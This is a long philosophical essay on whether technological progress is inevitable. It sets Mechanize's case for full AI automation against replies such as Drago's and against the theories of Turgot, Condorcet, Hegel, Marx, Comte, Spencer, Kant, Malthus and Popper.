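# The idea of unstoppable progress, and whether technology must follow one path or serve human interests

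## Four claims contained in the idea of unstoppable progress

The idea of progress is the belief that the human condition has improved over the course of history and will keep improving. It became a doctrine in eighteenth-century Europe, flourished in the nineteenth century and lost most of its philosophical defenders in the twentieth. A similar belief about technology has lasted longer. Many people readily say that machines are bound to become more powerful and that nobody can do much about it, even if they would hesitate to say that humanity is bound to become happier or more just.

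Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published an unusually complete version of this belief in October 2025. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They conclude that little can stop full automation and that "We should be glad."

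Their argument contains four claims:

1. The continuation claim: development goes on without limit.
2. The single-path claim: development moves forward through one order of stages.
3. The inevitability claim: no human choice can stop development or change its course.
4. The benefit claim: development makes human lives better.

Barnett and colleagues support some of the four claims better than others. For the single path, they cite inventions that two people made independently at almost the same time, and for inevitability, they cite failed attempts to suppress useful technologies. For benefit, they list hopes such as medical cures, longer lives and an end to chronic pain. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism (the view that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society, or both), objects that this last part offers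 possibilities but no evidence. The objection is fair, because two inventors reaching the telephone on the same day may be evidence about how invention works, but not about whether people will be glad of what comes next.

### Progress and technological development

Continuation, single path and inevitability are claims about what happens. Benefit is a claim about whether it is good, which needs a different kind of support. Progress is change for the better by some stated standard, whereas technological development is growth in what tools, machines and techniques can do, whether or not anyone gains from it.

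In *Philosophy and Politics* (1947), the philosopher Bertrand Russell drew the same line between progress and change in general. He called change a scientific notion and progress an ethical one, so that "change is indubitable, whereas progress is a matter of controversy". His example was evolution, which began with harmless trilobites and butterflies and in time produced Nero, Genghis Khan and Hitler. The historian Sidney Fay applied the point to more recent events in *The Idea of Progress* (1947), telling American historians that science cannot settle whether the atomic bomb, the New Deal or birth control moved civilisation in a desirable direction. Records can still show whether fewer children die than a century ago, but not how much that gain should count against a different kind of loss.

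Anyone who speaks of progress should say by what standard they judge it. The Roots of Progress essay *What is progress?* gives some awkward examples. Doctors speak of the progress of a disease. The biologist David Graber valued wild nature for its own sake, and by that standard nearly everything humans do is the opposite of progress. A Lutheran judged a society chiefly by the share of its people who are baptised and go to church regularly. The essay then separates "progress in capabilities", our ability to do whatever we decide on, from "progress in outcomes", which for a humanist means human well-being. Technological development is entirely progress in capabilities.

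The benefit claim links technological advance to human well-being, and its more careful defenders argue for that link instead of assuming it. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress organisation, holds that science, technology and industry are good because they ultimately promote human well-being, not in themselves, and sets out to defend this view in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. In ordinary speech, though, people usually call any increase in what machines can do "technological progress", and the word "progress" implies a benefit before anyone has argued for one.

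### How the claims come apart

A technology can keep developing and still do harm. Nuclear weapons are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional weapons, and states kept stockpiling them despite international efforts at control. Barnett and colleagues use this history to show how hard it is to stop a technology that gives a decisive advantage. The same history also shows that technical growth can leave people far worse off, as it did in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Believers in deterrence will answer that the weapons have prevented larger wars. They may have, but the evidence would have to come from the history of wars, not from the explosive power of the bombs.

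Development can also benefit people while depending on a choice. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize with the example of renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, he writes, and subsidies and investment sustained the alternatives while they could not compete. They now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Governments could have withheld the money at any point in those years. It is hard to know whether that would have ended wind and solar power or only delayed them by some decades, so the case is strong evidence that choices set the timing but weaker evidence that choices could have prevented the result.

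A third possibility is that the broad course of development is inevitable but the details are not. Scribes wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo strips in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Barnett and colleagues count these as one technology that several civilisations reached separately, using the materials they had. Even if they are right that any large state would eventually have writing, the material, the script and who learned to read were all still open, and who learned to read mattered a great deal to the people concerned.

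Drago and Mechanize disagree largely about where the outline of technological progress ends and the detail begins. Drago grants that most technologies depend on earlier ones, and that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution. But Drago argues that at a given level of technology, people can choose what to build first. For example, they can develop defences against cyberattack without waiting for better means of attack. Drago treats the difference between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them as a detail people can still influence, while Barnett and colleagues treat it as part of the outline, because they expect full replacement to win out eventually by costing less.

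It is also logically possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. A single path does not make progress along it inevitable, just as a person can stand still on a staircase whose steps have a fixed order. Another response to Mechanize, *human agency at stake*, accepts that people discover the order of inventions rather than design it, but treats the role of human agency as a separate question. Inevitable progress need not continue forever, either. Something that no human decision can halt may still reach a physical limit, as the stream in the Mechanize comparison does when it stops at the valley floor.

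People combine the claims in different ways. In a 2023 manifesto quoted in The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, the investor Marc Andreessen describes an economic machine that "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward", but warns that nothing guarantees this and that people must push to keep it going. He claims continuation and benefit, but not inevitability. Others can claim inevitability without benefit. *The inevitability fetish* repeats a charge from the newsletter *The Convivial Society* that technology companies use talk of inevitability to sell the public a "necessary, if not necessarily desirable future".

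The claims are often made together, so an argument about one can be mistaken for an answer to another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the call. President Trump responded that AI would bring "more good than bad", according to Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026). That may be true, but Amodei could agree and still want a slowdown, since a technology can do more good than harm and do better still at a slower pace. The call shows that some of the people building AI do not regard its speed as fixed, though not whether they can change it.

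### Three meanings of "non-linear"

People often reply to believers in progress that progress is not linear. This can mean at least three things, which bear on different claims.

It can mean reversal, in which a society loses something it could once do. Drago mentions a Greek mechanical computer of the second century BC that tracked the heavens and was unmatched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. How heavily reversals count against the continuation claim depends on how long the loss lasts and how much is lost. In both of these cases, later engineers regained the lost abilities and went well beyond them.

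Technology can branch, meaning that societies with similar knowledge develop it in different ways. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but built no carts. The Maya built raised, paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, and carried loads along them without wheels. Branching is evidence against the claim that technology must follow a single path, but not against the claim that progress will continue, since capability can grow along every branch at once.

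Development can also be non-linear because its speed changes. Something that starts at 100 and gains 10 units a year grows in a straight line and reaches 300 after twenty years. If it gains 10 per cent a year instead, it reaches about 673, and the gap keeps widening. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil believes that technology follows the second kind of curve. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes this "law of accelerating returns", from which Kurzweil concludes that a merger of human and machine intelligence is inevitable and will come by 2045. This acceleration contradicts none of the four claims. Kurzweil offers it as proof of the inevitability claim, but past acceleration alone cannot prove that people had no alternative or that they will carry on.

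### When a smooth trend stops benefiting people

None of these three meanings covers the case in which technology keeps advancing but people stop benefiting from it. This can happen without technical progress reversing, branching or changing speed, because human benefit is a different quantity.

For example, suppose an economy's output grows by 7 per cent a year, while the share of it that people receive in any form shrinks by 8 per cent a year and the rest goes into more machines. Each year people receive about 98 per cent of what they received the year before (1.07 × 0.92 ≈ 0.98). After forty years output has grown about fifteenfold, but people receive only a little over half of what they did at the start. A chart of output alone would show a smooth rise and no sign of this decline. One account of how people's share could shrink this way is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence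 over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step.

Things other than income can also fall behind. *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on a future in which AI goes well and GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, rises "a hundredfold or even a thousandfold", yet most people have little to look forward to. The complaint is about something other than money, and Hanania thinks it asks for the impossible. The two could agree on every growth figure for that future and still disagree about whether it would be progress, because they disagree about what counts as progress.

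Benefit can also grow while development stands still. A vaccine that already exists can reach more children every year without anyone improving it.

### Predetermined and open-ended accounts of progress

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry (Tam and Lange, 2024), which deals with moral and political progress, distinguishes teleological accounts from other accounts, a contrast that cuts across the four claims. Teleological accounts explain history by an end or goal towards which it moves, and Hegel's is the most developed. These accounts hold that progress is predetermined, so no human effort or institution can alter its direction. They also hold that it is global, meaning that it concerns humanity as a whole and local setbacks are temporary, and that it is linear, moving from one epoch to the next.

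Tam and Lange find a contrasting view emerging among recent philosophers, that progress is "merely possible, open-ended, local, and non-linear". It is open-ended because it has no final goal. The philosopher Philip Kitcher speaks of "progress from" as opposed to "progress to", meaning that people solve the problem in front of them, the solution brings new problems, and nothing fixes where the sequence leads. It is local because groups face different conditions, and because one group can advance in one respect and not in another. Many people in Western societies now accept that animals have moral standing, for example, but most still eat the products of factory farms. "Non-linear" refers to the path of progress rather than its speed, since these philosophers allow for major regressions and deny that societies pass through a set series of stages.

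Some theorists take a middle position, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry. They treat the laws of history as loose trends that constrain events without determining them.

The recent view does not refute Mechanize, because a person can believe both that moral progress is fragile and local and that inventions arrive in a fixed order. Barnett and colleagues also describe a course of events that is predetermined, worldwide and more or less linear, but has no guiding purpose. They attribute it to physical constraints and economic incentives. Drago calls their position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before each person's birth who will be saved. The comparison fits their conclusion better than their reasoning, because Calvin appealed to a divine decree, while Barnett and colleagues appeal to patents, smuggled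 machinery and failed bans, which historians can check.

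## Progress as a law of history

Several philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries claimed that history as a whole follows a law of improvement, which is a larger claim than Mechanize makes. They disagreed about where the law came from, and historians still disagree about how old the belief is.

### Whether the ancients believed in progress

The Cambridge historian J. B. Bury thought the belief in progress was modern. In *The Idea of Progress* (1920), he defined it as the view that "civilisation has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". He added that this movement must come from human nature, because if it depended on an external will, nothing would guarantee that it continued, and the idea of progress would revert to the idea of Providence.

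The Greeks and Romans fail this test. Plato described a world-cycle of 72,000 years, with order in the first half and decay in the second, and placed his own age in the second half. Greek writers also believed in *moira*, a fixed order that kept gods and men in their places, so human advance towards perfection would have seemed to violate that order. The Roman Stoic Seneca is harder for Bury to dismiss, because he predicted that later generations would marvel at his contemporaries' ignorance. Bury answers that Seneca valued science as a few philosophers' escape from a miserable world, expected wickedness to grow along with knowledge, and believed that fire and flood periodically wipe out human life.

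The American sociologist Robert Nisbet read many of the same authors and called Bury's view a misconception. In a bibliographical essay also called *The Idea of Progress*, Nisbet's definition requires only the belief that mankind has advanced, is advancing and may be expected to go on advancing. He finds this belief as early as the poet Hesiod, around 700 BC. Nisbet argues that Hesiod, usually remembered for a tale of decline from a golden age, also believed in reform, if good men would rally to it. Late in the sixth century BC, Xenophanes wrote that the gods did not reveal everything at the beginning and that men discover what is better by searching. Among Christian writers, Nisbet gives most weight to Augustine, who compared the history of God's people to the education of one person and, on Nisbet's reading, expected a last age of happiness on earth before the Day of Judgement. Nisbet argues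 that modern thinkers kept this scheme but removed God from it.

Nisbet and Bury disagree most plainly about the Roman poet Lucretius, who described how people rose from a naked and shelterless life to houses, ships and sciences. Nisbet stresses that Lucretius thought humanity was still in its infancy, while Bury stresses that he expected the universe to fall into ruins and took no interest in the time before that. Both may be right, since a person can expect more inventions without expecting human life to keep improving. Nisbet's passages show that ancient writers recognised past advances and that some expected more knowledge. They are weaker evidence on Bury's question, which was whether anyone in antiquity thought human nature guaranteed a general improvement. Nisbet has a better case about Christianity, and Bury partly concedes it by crediting medieval theology with dropping the idea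 that history moves in cycles and giving the whole of history a goal.

### Turgot on war and error

In December 1750, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a twenty-three-year-old theology student who later became finance minister to Louis XVI, gave an address at the Sorbonne titled *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*. He argued that plants and animals repeat the same cycle in every generation, while human beings use speech and writing to build up a "common treasure" of knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to.

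Turgot argued that errors contribute to progress. He reasoned that people studying nature see effects and have to guess at the causes, so they test one hypothesis after another against the facts and reach the truth by eliminating the mistaken ones. He also noticed that learning and technique can advance independently. The sciences declined in the Middle Ages, but craftsmen still had needs to meet, and Europe acquired paper, windmills, clocks, spectacles and the magnetic compass.

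Turgot defends war in *Notes on Universal History*. He argues that if early peoples had listened to reason and justice, nobody would have seized anyone else's land, and humanity would have stayed mediocre for ever, divided into many small nations with separate languages and narrow ideas. He credits conquest with mixing peoples and spreading what each of them knew. He compares fallen empires to the oaks of American forests, which rot and feed the trees that replace them.

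Turgot therefore holds the continuation and benefit claims, for humanity as a whole and over long periods. He also holds something close to the single-path claim, since he thinks that peoples pass from hunting to herding to farming and that every step can be seen in the world of his own day. He allows exceptions, because herding began only where there were animals to tame. He is less definite about inevitability. Liberty Fund's *Turgot and Enlightened Progress* reports that he disliked the determinism of the political philosopher Montesquieu. Turgot also thought that priests in Egypt and emperors in China had brought learning to a standstill, so a government could stop progress in its own nation while other nations continued to advance.

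The weak point in Turgot's argument is his statement that no change has ever failed to bring some benefit, because every change at least adds to experience. Hardly any event could refute this, though a disaster from which nobody recovered or learned anything would count against it. The statement also establishes very little, since even a war that killed a third of a population would satisfy it if the survivors learned to build thicker walls. Turgot needs the gains to exceed the losses, but he never weighs one against the other.

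### Condorcet's argument step by step

The mathematician Condorcet turned Turgot's sketch into an argument. He wrote it in hiding, after the revolutionary government had ordered his arrest, and died in a prison cell in 1794. The book came out in French in 1795 and is usually known in English as the *Sketch*. The first American edition, *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, sets out to show that nature has put no limit on the improvement of human faculties. Condorcet writes that progress may go faster or slower but can never go backwards while the earth and its laws stay roughly as they are.

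Condorcet begins with the growth of knowledge. He takes seriously the objection that the facts of nature are inexhaustible but a finite mind might eventually fill up. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he answers that as facts multiply, people learn to group them under general laws and to state those laws more simply. Proofs that once took a genius become school exercises. He says a young man leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had found out by deep study. In his view, knowledge can keep growing even if human intelligence stays the same, because the methods improve.

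Progress also requires people to keep what they discover. Condorcet knew that Greek science had been lost to much of the world, and he blamed Roman tyranny and poor communication between peoples. He thought printing had removed the danger of another such loss. A censor could once destroy the few manuscript copies of a book, but after the invention of the press he would have to watch every printer in the world indefinitely. Condorcet judged that censorship would fail if printing remained free in even one place.

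The third step in Condorcet's argument is that better knowledge leads to better conduct. He thinks most wrongdoing comes from people mistaking their own interest, or from bad laws and prejudices that set their interest against everyone else's. Better political science leads to better laws, and education lets ordinary people see through deception. He proposes, for example, using the mathematics of probability to pool savings so that workers have an income in old age and widows and orphans are not ruined. He also argues for equal rights for women, because the inequality began in the abuse of strength and no difference of body or intellect justifies it. He concludes that nature has joined truth, happiness and virtue in an unbreakable chain.

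The step from the spread of knowledge to the growth of liberty and virtue has the least support. Condorcet admits in his introduction that the three have so often appeared apart that people think them incompatible. He expects them to become inseparable once knowledge has spread widely enough, but his history cannot confirm that prediction. Germany in the 1930s and 1940s is strong evidence against it, because a well-schooled, scientifically advanced country used its knowledge for mass murder.

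In the last step of his argument, Condorcet claims that this progress has no known limit. He acknowledges an obvious possible limit, which is that better farming supports more people until their numbers outgrow the food. He replies that this moment is very distant and that nobody can say what future chemistry will turn into food. If it does come, he argues, people will by then understand that they owe future beings happiness rather than mere existence, and will have fewer children. Thomas Malthus attacked this reply in 1798.

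#### From no known limit to no limit

Condorcet distinguishes two meanings of "indefinite" progress, using the length of human life as his example because it can be expressed in numbers. If the average life is 40 years and gains 20 years in the first century, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, halving each time, it will keep rising but never reach 80. If it instead gains 10 years every century, it will eventually exceed any given figure. Under both laws, life lengthens by 10 years in the second century, so a person with only that century's records could not tell which law it was following.

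Condorcet says that we do not know where the limit of human perfectibility lies, or whether there is one. But earlier in the same chapter he says that experience gives the strongest reasons to believe that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes". This claim about nature goes further than his evidence, which covers only what people have found out so far. The historian Keith Michael Baker, who translated this chapter of the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 2004, warns that "perfectibility" suggested absolute perfection less strongly in eighteenth-century French than it does in English, and often prefers "betterment". On that reading, Condorcet claims less about where progress leads, but he still asserts that it cannot be reversed.

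Bury doubted that three or four hundred years of uninterrupted scientific advance could justify any conclusion about the next four hundred centuries. Instruments might reach a point where they cannot be improved, or the human intellect might meet something it cannot understand. He thought nobody could prove that this would or would not happen, and he called belief in progress an act of faith.

Condorcet holds all four claims, two of them with qualifications. He says that no power can stop progress, but near the end of the introduction he asks whether the coming revolution will be a happy one only if people help it with all their strength. In his view, people's choices affect how fast progress comes and how much they suffer for it. He partly constructs the single path himself, by choosing facts from different nations and combining them into the hypothetical history of one people. He thinks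 progress benefits humanity in general, but not necessarily everyone. He expects European settlers to "civilize or cause to disappear" the peoples of the American interior, and lists this among the effects of progress.

### Hegel and Marx

Condorcet's law depends on ordinary causes such as writing, schools and printing presses. G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on world history in Berlin in the 1820s, looked for a cause that could not have failed to operate. He saw history as the process by which Spirit, or reason, comes to know itself. Since the essence of Spirit is freedom, the process appears in the world as a series of increasingly free states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four stages: the oriental empires, Greece, Rome and the Germanic world after the Reformation. Hegel said in the lectures that the East knew that one man is free, Greece and Rome that some are, and the Germanic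 peoples that all are. He thought ambitious men bring about the next stage unintentionally while pursuing their own ends, and he called this the cunning of reason. He also considered wars part of history's plan, whereas Turgot had thought they happened to do good.

Hegel holds more firmly than anyone before him that history follows a single path and that progress along it is inevitable. He does not claim that progress benefits people in the usual sense, because he measures it by freedom rather than happiness. He told his students that the periods of happiness are the blank pages of history. He also does not need progress to continue forever, since in his account Spirit reaches its goal.

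It is hard to say what could count against Hegel's theory. According to the encyclopedia, it follows from the theory that anyone who knows history's logic can predict the future. But in the preface to the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel wrote that philosophy does not have this role and understands an age only as it is ending. No event can contradict a theory that is applied only in hindsight and in which every catastrophe is a necessary step. The theory's stages are easier to test. The sequence would be wrong if freedom had developed in China or India without passing through Greece and Rome, or had been lost for good in the countries where Hegel thought it complete.

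Karl Marx kept Hegel's idea of a historical sequence but replaced Spirit with technology as its driving force. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he begins with the productive forces, meaning tools, materials, skills and labour. People use these under relations of production, chiefly rules about who owns what. The rules help production grow for a while and then begin to hold it back. A period of social revolution follows, and new rules replace the old ones. Marx names the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois economies as successive epochs.

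The Stanford entry classes Marx with Hegel as a teleological thinker, for whom history has a goal of its own. The 1859 preface can also be read as an ordinary causal theory, in which a class overthrows rules that obstruct production because it gains by doing so. His other writings do not settle the question. In the first preface to *Capital* (1867), he told German readers that the more industrial country shows the less developed one its own future. Ten years later, in a letter to a Russian journal, he objected to a critic who had turned his account of western Europe into a path every people is fated to follow. In 1881 he told the revolutionary Vera Zasulich that the Russian village commune might be a starting point for social renewal. The *Communist Manifesto* even allows that a class struggle may end in the ruin of both sides.

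Marx clearly holds that productive power tends to grow, but he makes the single-path and inevitability claims only in some works. On the benefit claim, he holds that under capitalism machinery increases wealth but makes many workers' lives worse, and that the general benefit arrives only when ownership changes. Societies whose property rules held production back for many centuries without a revolution would count against the theory. The revolution of 1917 counts against at least the stricter version, because it took place in Russia and not in the most industrial countries.

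### Comte, Spencer and the ladder of stages

Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who gave sociology its name, based his law of progress on changes in how people explain the world. According to his *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830–42), every branch of knowledge goes through three stages. People first explain events by the will of gods, then by abstract essences or forces, and finally by regularities they can observe. The simpler and more general sciences reach the third stage sooner, so astronomy comes before chemistry, chemistry before biology, and the study of society last. Comte thought political action could speed up or delay this progression but not change its order.

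Comte believed that development follows a single path and is inevitable, and he thought it brought improvement. In his account no stage follows the third, so any further progress happens within it. A science that skipped a stage, or a society that permanently returned from observation to divine explanation, would be evidence against his theory. A more awkward problem for the theory is that one person can easily use all three kinds of explanation in a day.

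Comte also shows that people who declare limits can be as wrong as those who deny them. In 1835 he wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen began to identify elements from the lines in their light, and astronomers soon identified elements in the sun.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer treated progress as a law of all nature. In "Progress: Its Law and Cause" (1857), he objects that people think of progress only in terms of human happiness, and he defines it instead as differentiation, the change from a uniform thing to one with many unlike parts. An embryo develops in this way, and so, he argues, do the earth's crust, languages, governments and trades. In his view, complexity is bound to increase because every force has more than one effect. Lighting a candle produces heat, light and several gases, each with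 further effects, and the railway engine altered trade, travel and habits.

At this point the essay describes development without judging whether it is beneficial. But Spencer ends by calling progress a "beneficent necessity" outside human control. He gives reasons to think that progress will continue and is inevitable, but nothing in his argument from multiplying effects shows why it should be beneficial. A tax code, for example, can become more differentiated every year without becoming better. Lasting simplification, as when an empire breaks up and its specialised trades disappear, would count against both continuation and inevitability. Spencer later accepted that societies often regress, and that their evolution branches instead of following a line.

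Other writers held that all societies climb the same stages, some faster than others, a theory called unilineal social evolution. The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan gave its best-known version in *Ancient Society* (1877). Morgan divided history into savagery, barbarism and civilisation, split the first two into three grades each, and marked the steps mostly by techniques: fire and fishing, the bow, pottery, domestic animals or irrigated crops, iron and then the alphabet. Under this scheme, living peoples on the lower steps could be treated as examples of how everyone else's ancestors had lived, which is Turgot's idea that all the ages of history can be seen in the world at once.

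Morgan's scheme combines the single-path claim with a ranking of societies. It is easier to test than Hegel's, and it fits the evidence badly. Morgan placed most Polynesians in the middle grade of savagery, which he marked by fire and fishing. Yet Hawaiians had large irrigated fields and powerful hereditary chiefs, and their ancestors had crossed thousands of kilometres of open ocean. They lacked pottery, a marker of a higher grade, but had several things that Morgan ranked above it. A society can evidently rank high in one respect and low in another, so the techniques do not form a single sequence.

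### Two readings of Kant

Immanuel Kant wrote earlier than any of these men except Turgot, and may have claimed the least. His *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) starts from population tables. Each marriage is a free choice, but the yearly number of marriages in a large country is fairly regular, so history too may have a pattern that no individual intends. He calls the mechanism "unsocial sociability". People need company but also want their own way, and their rivalry forces them to develop their talents, just as trees in a forest grow straight because they compete for light. He argues that rivalry also drives individuals to accept law, and that war and the cost of arms will eventually drive states into a league of nations.

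On one reading, Kant thinks nature carries out a plan for history whether or not people cooperate. In his eighth thesis he describes "Nature's secret plan" to bring about a perfect constitution, and in the seventh he asks whether it is reasonable to find purpose in every part of nature but deny it to the whole. Kant would then hold the inevitability claim and a version of the single-path claim in which the destination is fixed but the stages are not. A war that permanently ended civilisation would refute him. His argument about purpose has also lost its basis since Darwin, because biologists can explain why an organ is useful without supposing that anyone intended it.

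The other reading treats the plan as an assumption people are entitled to make. Kleingeld (1999), in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, calls it a regulative principle, which guides inquiry without counting as knowledge, and says that Kant thought the facts confirmed it but did not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also prefers this reading, while noting that it is contentious. On this reading, people should think as if progress were nature's plan, because hope and responsible action would otherwise make little sense. The text supports this reading well, since Kant says that experience reveals "something, but very little" of the path, and in the ninth thesis he offers the plan as a "guiding thread" for historians and a consoling view of the future. Read this way, he says that progress is possible and that people may act on the hope of it, but he asserts none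 of the four claims as fact.

On either reading, he severely qualifies the claim that progress benefits people. He writes that nature seems to have cared more about human self-respect than about human well-being, and he finds it strange that generation after generation should work on a building that only the last will live in.

Merritt's *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress* sets out the dispute between Kant and the Berlin philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that individuals improve while mankind as a whole moves back and forth within fixed limits. Kant answered in 1793 that everyone has a duty to help make posterity better, and that past failures do not cancel this duty unless someone can prove that success is impossible. This leaves the sceptic with a lot to prove, and Kant with less to prove than if he had claimed that progress is a law of history. *Duty, nature, right*, a study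 of Kant's reply, finds that he has no conclusive answer to how an individual should act on this duty.

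## Objections to a law of progress

In 1798, five years after Kant answered Mendelssohn, the English clergyman Thomas Malthus proposed a mechanism that would keep mankind within fixed limits. He named Condorcet on the title page of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* among the writers he was answering, and he directly disputed the claim that progress would continue.

### Malthus on population and food

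Malthus starts from two assumptions: people need food, and sexual desire will not fade. He thought that a population with nothing to check it would double every twenty-five years, as he believed the population of the United States had done. For food he made what he considered a very generous allowance. Every twenty-five years, he supposed, the world could add as much output as it produced at the start. If both quantities begin at 1, they grow like this:

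| Years | Population | Food | Food per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 256 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 13 | 0.003 |

A population cannot grow 512-fold if its food supply grows only tenfold, so something must lower births or raise deaths long before then. Malthus called checks that lower births preventive and checks that raise deaths positive. The positive checks were chiefly hunger, disease and war. If farming improves, more children survive, and the larger population pushes the poor back to bare subsistence. In such a world, knowledge can keep growing without making most people better off.

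Condorcet had expected population to outgrow the food supply only in the distant future, but Malthus replied that population had been pressing on food throughout history. He also rejected the step from "no known limit" to "no limit". His example was Leicestershire sheep, which were bred for small heads and legs. Nobody could say exactly how small these would get, but Malthus argued that a sheep's head would clearly never be as small as a rat's.

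Malthus's two series did not come true. The world had about one billion people in 1800 and a little over eight billion in 2025. At Malthus's rate of doubling, it would have had 512 billion. The eightfold rise in population was smaller than the tenfold rise he allowed for food, so even that slower growth in food would have fed everyone. In fact, food output grew faster than population. Farmers ploughed the grasslands of North America and Argentina, railways and steamships carried the grain, and from the 1910s chemists made nitrogen fertiliser from air. In the 1960s, plant breeders introduced short-stemmed wheat and rice with much higher yields.

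Malthus's larger mistake was about births. Across nineteenth-century Europe, families grew richer and then had fewer children, the reverse of what his theory predicted. Parents needed fewer births once most children survived, schooling made each child more expensive, and contraception and women's education spread. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two. Condorcet had predicted that people would choose smaller families, but Malthus had dismissed the means of doing so as vice. In his second edition, in 1803, Malthus accepted "moral restraint", meaning late marriage and chastity until then, as a check on population that need not involve misery. This made his theory more accurate but much weaker as an objection to Condorcet.

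Malthus described the past better than he predicted the future. English wages rose after the Black Death killed a large part of the population, and fell again in the sixteenth century as the population recovered. His arithmetic also still holds. If one quantity grows by a fixed percentage and another by a fixed amount, the first will eventually overtake the second. This is a reason to doubt that population can grow forever on a finite planet, but it does not show when the limit will come, and it does not apply to a population that stops growing.

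### Popper on predicting history

Malthus could not have allowed for fertiliser made from air, because nobody yet knew how to make it. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper turned this kind of ignorance into a general argument against the inevitability claim. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that social science can find laws of history and foretell the future from them. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the proof from Popper's preface, which comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

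1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

Few people dispute the first premise. Someone who believes, as Marx did, that production drives history still has to count technical knowledge as part of production.

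Popper defended the second premise by arguing that if we could anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow, we would already know it today. Someone who understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper admitted that this was not a strict proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

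Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies to Popper that if "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now by definition, but this does not show that any such knowledge will exist. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell a class that they do not know the answers to the questions they cannot answer, without showing that the exam contains any. The article concedes that unforeseen discoveries have been enormous in the past and will probably continue. For practical purposes, that gives Popper most of what he wanted. But he can no longer claim to have settled the matter by logic, and he is left relying on a pattern in past events, which is what he accuses historicists of doing.

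Another reply, from *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences*, is that the "original acts" on which history depends are predictable in principle. The paper accepts that Popper's argument works for a specially defined kind of original act, but argues that social developments do not depend on acts of that kind.

#### Conditional and broad forecasts

Popper said that his proof left economists free to predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and to test their theories that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that most scientific predictions are of this kind, saying only that if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict an eclipse outright only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Society is none of these, so success in predicting eclipses gives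 no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions. *Large predictions in history* (2013) suggests that historians might predict from a theory of underlying mechanisms, as a biologist projects the spread of a disease through an isolated population of birds. This example rather supports Popper, since the birds, like the solar system, are isolated.

Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge is harder to apply to broad forecasts. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He was roughly right, though he could not have described the inventions that made it happen. Those who now call full automation inevitable are also making a broad forecast. They do not claim to know how the machines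 will work, so Popper's argument does not directly apply to them.

Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He thought that people believed in laws of history partly because they noticed "trends such as technical progress" and mistook them for laws. He also used the example of population growth, and remarked that a trend that has lasted for thousands of years may change within a decade. Fertility in many countries has since changed almost that fast. Anyone who says that technology will keep advancing therefore has to say what keeps it advancing and why that will last. Popper showed that nobody should infer a law of social development from a trend, but defenders of Marx have answered that he never showed such laws to be impossible, and this seems right.

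Even if Popper's argument succeeds completely, part of the inevitability claim survives, because an event can be inevitable even when nobody can predict its timing, as with an old man's death. Popper refutes people who claim to know the course of history scientifically. The philosopher Richard McDonough similarly thinks the argument works against certain "scientific" forms of historicism but not all of them. Whether human choices can alter the course of history is a separate question, which requires evidence about those choices.

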